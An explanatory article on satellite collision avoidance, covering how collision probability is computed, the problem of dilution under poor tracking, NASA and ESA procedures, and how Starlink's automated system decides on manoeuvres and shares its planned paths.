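# Autonomous collision avoidance among satellites and space debris: the risks that machine decision-making adds

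## What is a collision-avoidance manoeuvre, and who decides on it?

A collision-avoidance manoeuvre is a small, deliberate change to a satellite's orbit that makes it pass farther from another object than it otherwise would. The other object may be a working satellite or a piece of space debris, which is any man-made object in Earth orbit that no longer functions, including dead satellites, spent rocket stages, and fragments of either. The satellite usually changes its orbit by firing its thrusters briefly. On 30 April 2025, the International Space Station climbed by about half a kilometre to end a series of close passes with one debris object, apparently a piece of a Chinese rocket stage from 2005. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025), this was the station's 41st avoidance manoeuvre since 1999.

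Specialists at NASA's Johnson Space Center assess the threats to the International Space Station. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that satellites in Starlink, the American company SpaceX's internet constellation, made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds. The figure comes from SpaceX's filing with the US Federal Communications Commission. People cannot assess each of Starlink's cases, so software decides by a rule that people set beforehand.

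### Why objects in orbit meet at such speeds

Below about 1,000 kilometres, objects circle the Earth at 7.3 to 7.8 kilometres a second. This speed is harmless between two satellites that follow one another along the same orbit, because they hardly move relative to each other. But orbits tilt at different angles to the equator, and two such orbits, if circular and at the same height, cross at two points on opposite sides of the planet. If two objects travelling at speed v reach a crossing together, with an angle θ between their directions of travel, their relative speed is 2v·sin(θ/2). When v is 7.5 kilometres a second, their relative speed is 10.6 kilometres a second if they cross at right angles and 15 if they meet head-on.

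D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025), in *Space Safety and Sustainability*, put the typical impact speed of debris at around 14 kilometres a second. At that speed, a one-centimetre piece of aluminium carries about as much energy as thirty grams of TNT, or roughly a small hand grenade, and anything larger can end a mission. A fragment travels the length of a ten-metre satellite in less than a thousandth of a second, so a satellite cannot swerve on sight. Avoidance depends on predicting the encounter hours or days ahead. A predicted close approach is called a conjunction.

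The number of objects to predict is growing. By Pultarova's figures, the number of working spacecraft rose from around 10,000 in 2024 to about 16,000 in mid-2026, and Starlink accounts for more than 10,000 of them. The European Space Agency's count, updated on 2 November 2026, is similar, at about 15,800 (ESA, 2026). Surveillance networks track about 47,360 objects of all kinds. In *How we protected the UK and space in June 2026* (2026), the UK's National Space Operations Centre reported a net gain of 304 objects in the US catalogue that month. It also reported the break-up of a rocket body whose fragments analysts were still counting.

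The catalogue leaves out most objects in orbit. In low Earth orbit, the region up to 2,000 kilometres, American sensors have historically been unable to track objects smaller than about ten centimetres, although a newer radar, the Space Fence, can track some of them. ESA's statistical models estimate that 1.5 million pieces between one and ten centimetres are in orbit, along with 230 million between a millimetre and a centimetre. The 1.5 million larger pieces are big enough to destroy a satellite, but most are too small to track, so no manoeuvre can protect against them, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

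### What a collision does to an orbit

In 2009 Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one. Fragments from such a collision keep moving at orbital speed, on paths slightly different from those of the original satellites, and gradually spread around the Earth. NASA calculates that this accident and a Chinese anti-satellite test in 2007 together more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 kilometres.

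How long the fragments stay in orbit depends on their altitude. Most of those from a Russian anti-satellite test in 2021, at a fairly low altitude, burned up within a few years. The remains of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 are still in orbit, and ESA's *Annual Space Environment Report* (2026) lists them among the objects that caused conjunctions for satellites in 2025. Each fragment can hit something else, and ESA expects collisions among existing debris to increase the amount of debris in low Earth orbit even without further launches.

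In 2021, a Chinese satellite, YunHai 1-02, struck a small piece of Russian launch debris. This was only the fifth confirmed collision between catalogued objects, according to Silverstein (2023), in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*. Operators therefore have very few collisions against which to check their methods, and they work almost entirely with estimated risks.

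### One warning, from tracking to thruster firing

The American warning service began after the Challenger accident of 1986 as a safeguard for Space Shuttle crews. It grew to cover every operational satellite, especially after the 2009 collision. NASA's handbook of best practices for satellite operators (2026) describes how the service now works.

The decision to manoeuvre starts with observations from the radars and telescopes of the US Space Surveillance Network. Most of these sensors have other duties too, so nobody can order a new observation of a particular fragment at will. Military needs and crewed flights take priority, and the weather or the fragment's position relative to the sensors may make an observation impossible. The 18th Space Defense Squadron, a US Space Force unit at Vandenberg in California, uses the observations to maintain a catalogue of orbits, from which software can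 predict each object's path.

The operator of a working satellite usually has the better forecast of its path, because the operator knows how the spacecraft is built and when it will next fire its thrusters. For satellites in low Earth orbit, NASA asks operators to upload an ephemeris, a table of predicted positions and velocities, covering the next seven days. Each entry should include a covariance, which states how uncertain the prediction is in each direction. Satellites that dip below 500 kilometres need three new ephemerides a day, because air drag there makes forecasts lose accuracy quickly.

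The next step is screening, which the 19th Space Defense Squadron at Dahlgren in Virginia runs up to three times a day. Its software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along the satellite's predicted path and flags every object whose own path enters it. For each of these objects, it calculates the time of closest approach and the miss distance, which is the predicted separation at that time. The squadron then posts a conjunction data message (CDM) on Space-Track.org, the website through which the US military exchanges such data with operators. A CDM is a standard warning that gives the geometry of the encounter, its uncertainty and the probability of collision. The object that the satellite may have to avoid is called the secondary object.

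The squadrons leave the rest to the operator, who has to identify the few conjunctions that need a response. Most need none, because the squadrons' ellipsoid is far larger than the zone of real danger. The main measure is the probability of collision (Pc), the estimated chance that the two objects will touch, computed from their predicted paths, covariances and sizes. An operator's manoeuvre threshold is the Pc above which its rules call for a manoeuvre. NASA recommends a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and notes that much of the industry has settled on that value. It also tells operators to check the data first, because a manoeuvre could make matters worse if the last good tracking of the secondary object is too old.

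Nothing requires operators worldwide to use the same threshold, and agreeing on one would not settle everything, because estimates of the same collision risk can differ. Silverstein reports that in April 2021 the European Union's tracking service estimated a one-in-five chance that a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket body would collide, while other analyses put it at one in fifty. The two objects, neither of which could manoeuvre, missed each other.

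Once an operator decides to act, it has to choose when. An early burn can be smaller than a late one, but the risk usually falls as new tracking narrows the uncertainty, so operators that act early make more manoeuvres that turn out to be unnecessary because the objects would have missed each other anyway. NASA concedes that there is no clear rule for this trade-off and that mundane matters such as who will be on shift often decide the timing. It aims for a burn that cuts the probability of collision (Pc) by a factor of about thirty, from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 3 in a million. Operators commonly speed the satellite up or slow it down half an orbit before the encounter, because a change of speed at one point shifts the orbit most on the far side of the Earth.

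If the secondary object is a working satellite, its operator may be planning a manoeuvre too, and two uncoordinated burns can put both satellites on a worse course than before. The operators are supposed to contact each other, agree which satellite moves, and keep the other on its published path. D'Amico and colleagues note that they often do this by email.

The operator then submits a new ephemeris that includes the planned burn, and the screening runs again. The new CDMs show whether the changed path avoids the original hazard and whether it creates another one above the threshold. Routine screening runs only every eight hours, so an operator whose file just misses one round may wait up to 16 hours for a result. After this check, the satellite fires its thrusters. If the burn fails or differs from the plan, the operator should quickly submit another ephemeris, because other operators are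 still relying on the old one.

### Who does the work at NASA and ESA

The Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis programme (CARA) at the Goddard Space Flight Center coordinates collision avoidance for NASA's uncrewed missions. CARA collects predicted orbits from the missions and passes them to NASA contract analysts, who screen them on the military operations floor at Vandenberg. CARA then analyses the results and works out a response with the mission's operators. The operators plan and carry out any manoeuvre, and CARA reviews their choice.

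At ESA, the Space Debris Office in Darmstadt handles collision avoidance. *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC* (Schaus, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that starts when new CDMs or orbit files arrive. Software computes the Pc and draws up an avoidance plan if the Pc exceeds a reaction threshold. It can also plot how the Pc varies with the size of the burn, so that people can choose among options. A debris analyst monitors and controls the process from a web page. For the Sentinel Earth-observation satellites, a dedicated team has had this duty since 2022. The team has its own on-call telephone for automatic alerts and writes a short report with lessons learnt on every conjunction it escalates. An earlier process diagram by Funke, Bastida Virgili and colleagues (2018) also includes roles for flight dynamics specialists and spacecraft operators.

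Collision avoidance described as "manual" is therefore only partly manual. *Upgrade of ESA's collision avoidance system at ESOC* (Funke, Schaus and colleagues, 2024) describes the flow as largely automated. People step in to judge a case or commit a spacecraft to a manoeuvre, and much of the cost arises at these points. In a case study for the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, ESA mentions fifteen-second manoeuvres that interrupted a satellite's work for eight hours, as well as the expense of keeping experts available around the clock.

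### How much an operator can hand over

Operators can delegate the decision to software to different degrees:

- Software advises. It computes the Pc and raises an alert, and people work out what to do.
- Software plans and a person approves. ESA's chain reaches this point when it produces a manoeuvre plan for staff to accept, change or reject.
- Software acts and a person may veto. The manoeuvre goes ahead unless somebody on the ground stops it in time.
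- Software acts alone. People fix preauthorised limits in advance, and within them the satellite moves without asking anyone. Starlink is the main example: its system starts a manoeuvre when the Pc exceeds 3 in 10 million, far below NASA's recommended threshold.

In practice, it is not always clear whether humans have a veto. NASA wants every automated system to accept a command from the ground to pause or abort a planned manoeuvre, and to be able to suspend its automatic avoidance while another operator moves. A system that accepts such commands can still act alone for most purposes if nobody reviews the individual case before the burn. When there is a manoeuvre every 76 seconds, people can mostly intervene only by stopping the whole system or picking out a few special cases.

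Whether it runs on the ground or on the satellite, the software can either command a manoeuvre without anyone's approval or draft a plan and wait for permission. NASA worries more about on-board decisions because a satellite could compute and carry out a burn before its controllers or the operators of nearby satellites knew of it, leaving no chance to screen the new path. NASA therefore asks that such satellites send their plans to the ground early enough for screening, then follow them unless safety requires a change, even if a more efficient option appears.

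None of this requires machine learning. An automated system applies a decision rule without anyone approving each case, and the rule can be as simple as comparing a Pc with a fixed number, as Starlink's published trigger does. A learned system uses a decision rule or a prediction that machine learning has fitted to past data. ESA wants to automate more of the decision, as Siminski, Kovacic and Merz describe in a conference abstract, and has looked at machine learning as one possible aid. It held an open competition in autumn 2019. *Update on ESA's Space Safety Programme and its Cornerstone on Collision Avoidance* reports that ESA compiled 187,000 past conjunction alerts for the competition and asked entrants to model how the risk in each case would develop as the encounter approached.

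## How is the probability of a collision calculated, and when is it wrong?

Before the probability of collision (Pc) was developed, operators judged a conjunction only by its predicted miss distance. They couldn't tell how far off the prediction might be, so they had to treat even wide passes as threats. NASA notes that nearly all conjunctions with a predicted miss of less than five kilometres are safe. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) reports that false alarms were so frequent that operators assessed collision risk only in special circumstances. The Space Shuttle programme then developed the Pc, which accounts for the uncertainty in both orbits. Foster and Estes published the calculation in 1992.

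### From two predicted paths to one number

Only the relative position of the two objects at the time of closest approach matters, so the software subtracts one predicted position from the other. The length of the result is the miss distance, d. The software also adds the two covariances and assigns all the uncertainty to the secondary object. In any one direction, the squares of the errors add, so if one position is uncertain by 60 metres and the other by 80, their separation is uncertain by 100.

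The software treats the sizes similarly. It encloses each object in a sphere and adds the two radii to give R, the hard-body radius. It then models the satellite as a ball of radius R and the secondary object as a point, so a collision occurs when the point enters the ball.

As the ball flies past, it sweeps out a straight tube. An error along the tube changes only the moment at which the ball passes the point, so the software can ignore that direction and look at the encounter end-on, in the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity. There the tube appears as a disc of radius R. The possible positions of the secondary object form a two-dimensional bell curve, whose peak lies at a distance d from the centre of the disc. The Pc is the share of the bell curve that lies over the disc:

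Pc = 1/(2π√det C) · ∬ exp(−½ rᵀC⁻¹r) dx dy

Here C is the combined covariance in the plane, r is the vector from the secondary object's predicted position to a point on the disc, and the integral covers the whole disc.

The formula assumes that the encounter is short enough to treat both objects' paths as straight and their uncertainties as constant. This is reasonable for most conjunctions. Objects that close at 10 kilometres a second cross a kilometre in a tenth of a second, during which gravity bends each path by about four centimetres. The formula also assumes that position errors follow a normal distribution, that velocity errors are negligible, and that the two objects' errors are independent of each other. Finally, it assumes a single, distinct approach. Two satellites that drift side by side in nearly the same orbit don't meet this last condition, because their collision risk builds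 up over a long time. For such cases NASA uses slower methods, including simulations that draw thousands of possible paths at random.

### Why worse data can lower the Pc

A simpler formula shows how the result depends on the quality of the data. Suppose that the uncertainty in the plane is the same in every direction, with a standard deviation σ, and that the disc is small compared with σ. The bell curve then has nearly the same height all over the disc, and the Pc is roughly that height multiplied by the disc's area:

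Pc ≈ (R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

*A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this approximation because the full integral is slow to compute. Real uncertainties are never perfectly circular, but the behaviour is easy to see in the circular case.

The table gives the Pc for six values of σ in an encounter with a hard-body radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of 200 metres. It compares each Pc with NASA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and Starlink's trigger of 3 in 10 million.

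| Combined uncertainty σ | Pc, in chances per 10,000 | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.07 | no | yes |
| 100 m | 6.8 | yes | yes |
| 141 m | 9.2 | yes | yes |
| 1,000 m | 0.49 | no | yes |
| 2,700 m | 0.07 | no | yes |
| 20,000 m | 0.001 | no | no |

At first the Pc rises with the uncertainty, σ, because more of a wider bell curve lies over the disc. But widening the curve also flattens it, which eventually makes the Pc fall. The Pc peaks when σ equals d/√2, here 141 metres. When σ is 1,000 metres, the Pc has fallen to half of NASA's threshold, although the predicted miss distance is still 200 metres and only the data have become worse. Specialists call this effect dilution.

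A calculated probability of collision can be low because the two objects are known to be far apart, or because their positions are poorly known. NASA illustrates this with two cars in a large car park. If you know that one is parked on the left side and the other on the right, they are probably not next to each other. If you know nothing about where they are, they are still unlikely to be next to each other, because there are so many spaces.

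Dilution is a normal stage in a conjunction. A week before closest approach, the uncertainty is large and the Pc is low. As new tracking data narrows the bell curve, the Pc usually rises to a peak, then drops when it becomes clear that the objects will miss. A low Pc several days ahead therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The decision is difficult if the uncertainty is still large when the operator has to make it.

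A lower threshold gives partial protection. In the example, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 triggers a manoeuvre only when σ is between about 65 and 690 metres, while a threshold of 3 in 10 million triggers one when σ is between about 42 metres and 13 kilometres. However, the lower threshold also triggers many manoeuvres for encounters that would have been harmless.

### When the inputs are wrong

Dilution occurs even when the stated uncertainty is correct, but the stated uncertainty is often wrong. If the true σ in the example is 100 metres but the covariances imply 50, the software will compute a Pc of 0.07 in 10,000 instead of 6.8 in 10,000. An encounter well above NASA's threshold will then appear to be far below it.

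One cause is how tracking software calculates covariances. A common method uses the number and timing of the observations and the assumed accuracy of the sensors, but not how well the fitted orbit matched the observations. Predicting the orbit to the time of closest approach can distort the covariance further.

A single encounter cannot reveal the fault, because each prediction yields only one error, which may be large by chance. NASA therefore advises operators to compare many predictions with precise positions, for example from a satellite's GPS receiver. For each prediction, the analyst divides the error in each of three directions by its stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. (If the errors in different directions are correlated, the sum needs extra terms.) If the covariances are realistic, the sum should average 3. An average of 12 would mean that the real errors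 are about twice as large as stated. An average of 3 is still only weak evidence that the covariances are realistic, because two sets of errors can give the same average and differ greatly in how often extreme errors occur. Extreme errors matter here because, at a σ of 50 metres, a collision in the example would take an error of about four standard deviations.

This test is harder to apply to debris, which carries no GPS receiver, yet the debris often contributes most of the uncertainty. Newman (2026), in *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft*, illustrates a high-risk conjunction in which the NASA satellite has a small error ellipse and the debris has one so large that it extends past the edge of the picture.

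Air drag causes much of the error in predicted positions in low orbits. It mainly affects how far along its orbit an object will be, and it depends on the density of the upper atmosphere, which is hard to forecast, especially during solar storms. An operator's forecast of its own satellite's path can be less accurate than the 18th Space Defense Squadron's because, NASA finds, operators' software often uses a poorer model of air density. NASA needed months of comparisons to work out which source to prefer for particular missions.

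A wrong density forecast also affects both objects at once. If the air is denser than expected, both lose height faster and run ahead of their predicted positions. Their errors are then correlated, so adding the two covariances as if the errors were independent gives the wrong total. The true uncertainty in their separation may be larger or smaller than that total, depending on the geometry of the encounter. NASA offers free software that corrects for this.

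The size of the secondary object is often a guess. In the approximation, the Pc grows with the square of the hard-body radius, so doubling R quadruples the Pc. Operators rarely know which way a piece of debris is facing, so they enclose each object in a sphere. This is a cautious choice, because the sphere includes a lot of empty space around a satellite with long solar panels. The US military's CDMs often replace the disc with the square around it, which is quicker to compute and makes the Pc up to about 27 per cent higher when the disc is small. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, tells operators to expect such differences between NASA and US Department of Defense values for the same approach, and regards neither value as wrong.

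The Pc can be meaningless if the secondary object manoeuvres, because the covariance describes errors in tracking and prediction but not an engine burn that the other operator has not announced. Comparing several forecasts does not always help. In exercises run by the US Space Force, one company's prediction repeatedly differed from all the others and later proved better, as happens when only one company has noticed a manoeuvre. A method that followed the majority would have rejected that prediction as an outlier.

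Sometimes there is no usable Pc, occasionally because an object has no covariance and in other cases because the tracking is too old. NASA generally rejects a prediction that reaches further into the future than the period of tracking it is based on.

### The dispute over false confidence

Some statisticians argue that the Pc is misleading even when every covariance is correct (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017, *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*).

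The effect of uncertainty on the risk of a collision depends on whether the satellites' motion is uncertain or only our knowledge of it. Suppose two satellites are certain to collide, and one fires a badly controlled thruster that pushes it in a random direction. The stronger the push, the more likely it is to miss the other satellite, so in this case a wider spread of possible paths does make a collision less likely. Poor tracking also widens the spread of possible paths in the calculation, but it moves neither satellite, so two satellites on course to collide will still do so.

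Balch and colleagues then calculate how often a Pc threshold would catch a real collision. Assume that two objects are heading for a direct hit. Because of tracking errors, the predicted miss distance will not be exactly zero, and the Pc will vary with it. In the small-disc approximation, the chance that the Pc exceeds a threshold T is:

1 − 2T(σ/R)²

If the result is negative, the chance of detection is zero. Balch and colleagues apply a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA used at the time to mark high risk. They find that operators would detect 91 per cent of such collisions when σ is ten times R, 65 per cent when it is twenty times R, and none once it exceeds about 34 times R. For objects with a combined radius of five metres, that limit is an uncertainty of 170 metres, and uncertainties of hundreds of metres are common in conjunction analysis.

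Today's thresholds do better by the same formula. With R at 10 metres, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 catches half of all direct hits when σ is 500 metres and none when σ exceeds about 710 metres. A threshold of 3 in 10 million catches more than 99 per cent when σ is one kilometre. Balch and colleagues call the pursuit of small thresholds unproductive, which seems too harsh for a threshold this low. But they are right that no single threshold gives the same protection in every encounter, because the detection rate depends on the quality of the data.

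Their false confidence theorem generalises the point. For any true value, there is some false statement to which a method based on probabilities will almost certainly assign a high probability. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that hardly any of the probability can fall inside it. The statement "the true value lies outside this region" is false, yet it will nearly always receive a high probability. In most problems this statement is artificial and nobody cares about it, but in conjunction analysis it matters most, because the positions that amount to a collision fill a disc a few metres across, while the uncertainty extends over hundreds of metres. "The satellites will miss" therefore receives a high probability whether or not it is true.

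Balch and colleagues propose a different rule. The operator draws an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen level of confidence, and manoeuvres if the two ellipsoids overlap. The chosen confidence level limits the risk of missing a real collision. Poorer data make the ellipsoids larger and lead to more manoeuvres, instead of making a collision seem less likely.

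NASA replied in the 2023 edition of its handbook, objecting to the proposed remedy but not disputing the mathematics. It agrees that a low collision probability (Pc) based on poor data does not show that an encounter is safe. In NASA's view, the true probability of any particular collision is either 0 or 1, and the Pc describes only what an operator can infer from the available data.

One objection is the number of manoeuvres required. NASA cites an analysis of a satellite at 700 kilometres in which a rule based on overlapping ellipses required six to ten times as many manoeuvres as one based on Pc. Hejduk and Snow, who examined NASA's conjunction messages from October 2018 to December 2023, found a much larger gap. One day before closest approach, satellites at 600 to 800 kilometres had about one conjunction a year with a Pc above 1 in 10,000, while a simplified version of the ellipse rule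 would have flagged 78 a year. At 350 to 500 kilometres, where drag makes prediction harder, the figures were about 8 and 247. Responding to all 247 would mean a manoeuvre every day or two, and few missions could carry on their normal work at that rate.

NASA also considers the ellipse rule inconsistent. Operators already accept the risk from untracked debris, which NASA estimates makes up about five-sixths of the objects large enough to disable a satellite. Under the ellipse rule, an operator has to make a larger manoeuvre the less it knows about an object, yet it makes no manoeuvre for an object it knows nothing about. NASA prefers to treat a poorly tracked object with a low Pc like untracked debris and accept the risk.

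This comparison is limited because an operator can ask for better tracking of a catalogued fragment or move out of its way, but cannot avoid one that is missing from the catalogue. Catalogued objects also include the large ones, whose collisions would create by far the most debris. To allow for this, NASA suggests finding the highest Pc that any covariance could produce at the predicted miss distance when a collision would have severe consequences. If this maximum Pc is above the threshold, a more cautious approach may be justified.

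Hejduk and Snow's figures suggest that operators could handle the extra work of such a check. They counted the conjunctions in which the Pc was below 1 in 10,000 only because of dilution, while the maximum Pc was above that threshold. They found about one a year for each satellite in the higher band and three or four in the lower one. Acting on all of them would roughly double the number of serious cases to handle at the higher altitudes and increase it by about half at the lower ones. These numbers measure the burden on operators but not how many collisions the check would prevent, because collisions are too rare for anyone to count the missed ones.

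The maximum Pc can also miss collisions, because it is calculated as if the predicted miss distance were correct. With R at 10 metres, it exceeds 1 in 10,000 only if the predicted miss distance is less than about 600 metres. If two objects are heading for a direct hit and σ is one kilometre, the predicted miss distance will be that small only about 17 per cent of the time. Checking the maximum Pc against a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would therefore miss most such collisions, although the ordinary Pc at the same threshold would miss them all.

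### Where the 1-in-10,000 threshold comes from

NASA kept both the Pc and the 1-in-10,000 threshold in the 2026 edition of its handbook. It also recommends a manoeuvre whenever the predicted miss distance is smaller than the hard-body radius, though it expects this rule to matter only rarely.

NASA justifies the threshold by experience, saying that it has kept a sustainable balance between safety and disruption to missions. The right value for an operator depends on how much risk it will accept and how many conjunctions it can handle. According to the 2023 edition, most operators have in practice set their thresholds so that they manoeuvre about as often as they think they can sustain, which means the thresholds partly reflect workload. An operator whose satellites can manoeuvre easily and automatically can use a much lower threshold.

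Hejduk and Snow describe the same choice in statistical terms. NASA presumes that two objects will miss each other and acts only on good evidence that they will collide, which it takes to be a Pc above 1 in 10,000. Some critics would instead presume a collision until the data rule it out. The two approaches differ most when the data are poor, because the default presumption then determines whether the satellite moves.

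### What software misses if it uses only the Pc

NASA's analysts give "operational attention" to any conjunction with a Pc above 1 in 10 million, although only those above 1 in 10,000 require action. When the Pc is between these values, analysts can check whether the tracking data is recent and whether more is coming. Software that only compares the Pc with a threshold does not make these checks.

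In the table, the Pc is about 0.07 in 10,000 at a σ of either 50 metres or 2,700 metres. At 50 metres, it is low because the data are good and place the secondary object well clear of the satellite. At 2,700 metres, it is low only because the object's future position is so uncertain, and new tracking could raise it more than a hundredfold. A rule that uses only the Pc gives the same command in both cases. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the satellite stays where it is. With a threshold of 3 in 10 million, it manoeuvres in both cases, even though the data in the first already place the object well clear.

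A CDM includes the miss distance and the covariances, so software can usually check whether the uncertainty is large enough for dilution. Some products already do this. Satcat, a commercial service, detects such cases and also reports the maximum Pc, according to its *risk metrics* documentation.

In the opinion essay *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, Oktenli (2026) argues that two encounters with the same Pc may call for different actions if one involves old data, a satellite that can manoeuvre or a spacecraft with little fuel left. Oktenli wants every alert to include the age of the data, the source of the covariance and the main assumptions, and would give software less freedom to act as the data get worse. A rule based only on the Pc can already have a similar effect by accident, because dilution eventually pushes the Pc below any fixed threshold as tracking deteriorates,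 and the satellite stops responding.

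## How does Starlink's automated system decide to move a satellite?

Each Starlink satellite repeatedly checks its planned path against a list of nearby objects and changes the path if the risk of a collision is too high. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, a group that included NASA and SpaceX engineers, gives the most detailed account of this process. The paper predates a joint experiment planned for 2024, so some details may have changed. SpaceX's reports to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) give the trigger for a manoeuvre, and its guides for other operators show what it publishes about each satellite's path.

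### What the satellite knows

A Starlink satellite calculates its own position on board using satellite navigation and regularly sends the result to the ground. While it climbs to its working orbit or descends from it, the satellite follows a master trajectory that SpaceX has uploaded. In its working orbit, it has to stay inside a small imaginary box that SpaceX assigns to keep it in place among the other satellites. SpaceX has shrunk these boxes over time, so satellites now make small corrections often, in many cases daily.

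The satellite gets its information about other objects mainly from conjunction data messages (CDMs). The military screening that produces them runs every eight hours, which is too slow for a satellite that has to test a new path immediately. To avoid this delay, SpaceX uses a large screening volume around the satellite's predicted path, so that the CDMs describe most of the nearby traffic as well as the immediate threats. SpaceX uploads the CDMs to the satellite, which can then test many alternative paths against them without contacting the ground.

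The list can have gaps because newly launched satellites can go without military screening for between a day and several weeks, as SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in July. In three cases between December 2025 and May 2026, a fault at Space-Track.org also delayed a CDM until it was too late for the Starlink satellite to manoeuvre.

Ephemerides from other operators should help, but SpaceX reports that some never arrive and others are wrong. Some files give a path back to Earth for a satellite that is in a stable circular orbit, and others state uncertainties that are far too small.

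It is less clear how much commercial tracking data SpaceX buys. Starlink's review of the year, *Progress 2025*, mentions better data on other operators' objects but names no supplier. SpaceX also has its own tracking system, Stargaze, which uses cameras on the Starlink satellites.

### From a warning to a burn

About every ten minutes, the on-board software recalculates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours. It first checks whether the satellite will stay in its box or on its master trajectory, and plans one or more burns if it will not. It then compares the resulting path with the objects in the CDMs. If any conjunction is too risky, the software changes the path and checks again until the path meets the safety limits.

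Two parts of the software can change this plan. The part that keeps the satellite on course can change anything more than 12 hours ahead, and only the collision-avoidance part can change anything sooner. For satellites climbing or descending, the limit is three hours. Hejduk and colleagues report that a satellite in its working orbit typically fires its thrusters within about five hours of settling its plan, and a climbing or descending one within about an hour.

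A burn that removes one risk can create another more than 12 hours ahead. The system accepts this, and the satellite simply manoeuvres again.

Starlink's *Trajectories*, one of SpaceX's guides for other operators, includes a sample file from May 2026 with a planned avoidance burn. The thrusters fire for 990 seconds, or about 16 minutes, and speed the satellite up by only 0.3 metres a second, which raises the opposite side of its orbit by about a kilometre. Because the thrust is weak, the satellite has to start the burn well before the encounter.

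None of these documents explains how the software chooses between several safe paths. It might choose the one with the smallest burn, the lowest remaining risk or the least disruption to the internet service. They also don't give the probability of collision (Pc) that a Starlink satellite aims for after a manoeuvre. SpaceX does give a target Pc of 1 in a million or lower for a separate system that it wants to build, with up to a million orbiting data centres. Starlink satellites must aim for a Pc below 1 in a million, because a Pc at that level would already trigger another manoeuvre.

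SpaceX treats crewed space stations as a special case. Its *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* describes how the company designs its satellites' paths to avoid close approaches to the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station in the first place.

### The trigger and how it has changed

SpaceX's threshold was already 1 in 100,000 in April 2021, when SpaceX (2021) cited it in a filing about an encounter with a satellite of the internet company OneWeb. SpaceX (2022) gave the same figure in its July 2022 report and described it as ten times stricter than the industry standard. By July 2026 the threshold was 3 in 10 million, about 33 times lower. According to the 2026 report, SpaceX "nominally" uses this value, which leaves room for exceptions.

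The report also mentions "additional miss-distance-based criteria" without specifying them. They could be extra triggers, which make a satellite move away from a very close pass even if the Pc is low, or extra conditions, which keep it from moving for a wide pass even if the Pc is high enough to call for a maneuver. The difference matters because only extra triggers would protect against dilution.

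SpaceX says it takes a cautious approach to protect low Earth orbit, especially because it operates so many satellites. The size of the fleet is a good reason for a low threshold, because small risks add up. Suppose an operator ignores 10,000 encounters a year, each with a 5 in 100,000 chance of collision. Each is below NASA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, but together they would cause a collision about once every two years. If each chance were 2 in 10 million instead, the operator could expect one collision in 500 years.

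The price is a larger number of manoeuvres, particularly when the tracking is poor. The small-disc approximation from the previous section shows how much larger. With a hard-body radius of 10 metres, the satellite moves if the predicted miss distance is below these values:

| Combined uncertainty σ | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Threshold of 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 280 m | 440 m |
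| 500 m | 590 m | 1,800 m |

The number of objects that pass within a given distance grows roughly with the square of that distance. Starlink's threshold therefore requires about 2.5 times as many manoeuvres as NASA's when σ is 100 metres, and about nine times as many when σ is 500 metres. At a threshold of 3 in 10 million, better tracking that reduced σ from 500 metres to 100 would remove about 94 per cent of the manoeuvres in this example.

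SpaceX tells the FCC that its manoeuvres "carry considerable cost", but neither the 2022 report nor the 2026 one gives a figure for the propellant or the lost service. The propellant can be roughly estimated from the sample burn. SpaceX's second-generation satellites average about 46 avoidance manoeuvres a year. If the sample is typical and each manoeuvre changes the speed by 0.3 metres a second, the total is about 14 metres a second a year, or 70 over five years. Climbing from a parking orbit at 350 kilometres to a working orbit at 550 takes about 110, so five years of avoidance would use less propellant than that climb. Many older satellites don't have this much propellant to spare, so Starlink's threshold would not suit every operator.

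SpaceX doesn't promise the same threshold for all its satellites. In its application for the orbiting data centres, it commits only to 1 in 100,000 or lower.

### How other operators learn of the new path

Once the software has chosen a path, the satellite sends the details to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity. Ground software turns them into an ephemeris that includes the planned burns. The covariance in this file also reflects how far SpaceX lets the satellite drift before correcting its course.

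According to Starlink's instructions for satellite operators, SpaceX posts 72-hour ephemerides to Space-Track.org three times a day. Its own screening platform receives new seven-day ephemerides about every hour.

An operator who relies on Space-Track.org alone could miss a manoeuvre, because the site is updated about every eight hours and a Starlink satellite usually fires its thrusters within five hours of settling its plan. Even the hourly files may arrive late. The sample file was created five minutes after the planned start of the burn, although an earlier file may already have listed it.

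Hejduk and colleagues argue that this delay matters more than whether the computer is on the satellite or on the ground. If a satellite is in constant contact with the ground and its operator shares every plan immediately, planning on board is no more dangerous than planning on the ground. Other operators can also phone SpaceX's collision-avoidance staff, who are on call day and night.

### Stargaze

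Stargaze gives SpaceX tracking data that does not depend on the military's radars and telescopes. It uses star trackers, the small cameras that photograph the stars so that a satellite can work out which way it is pointing. These cameras sometimes also capture other satellites and debris. One sighting gives an object's direction but not its distance, so the software combines many sightings to estimate an orbit. It then predicts close approaches and issues CDMs.

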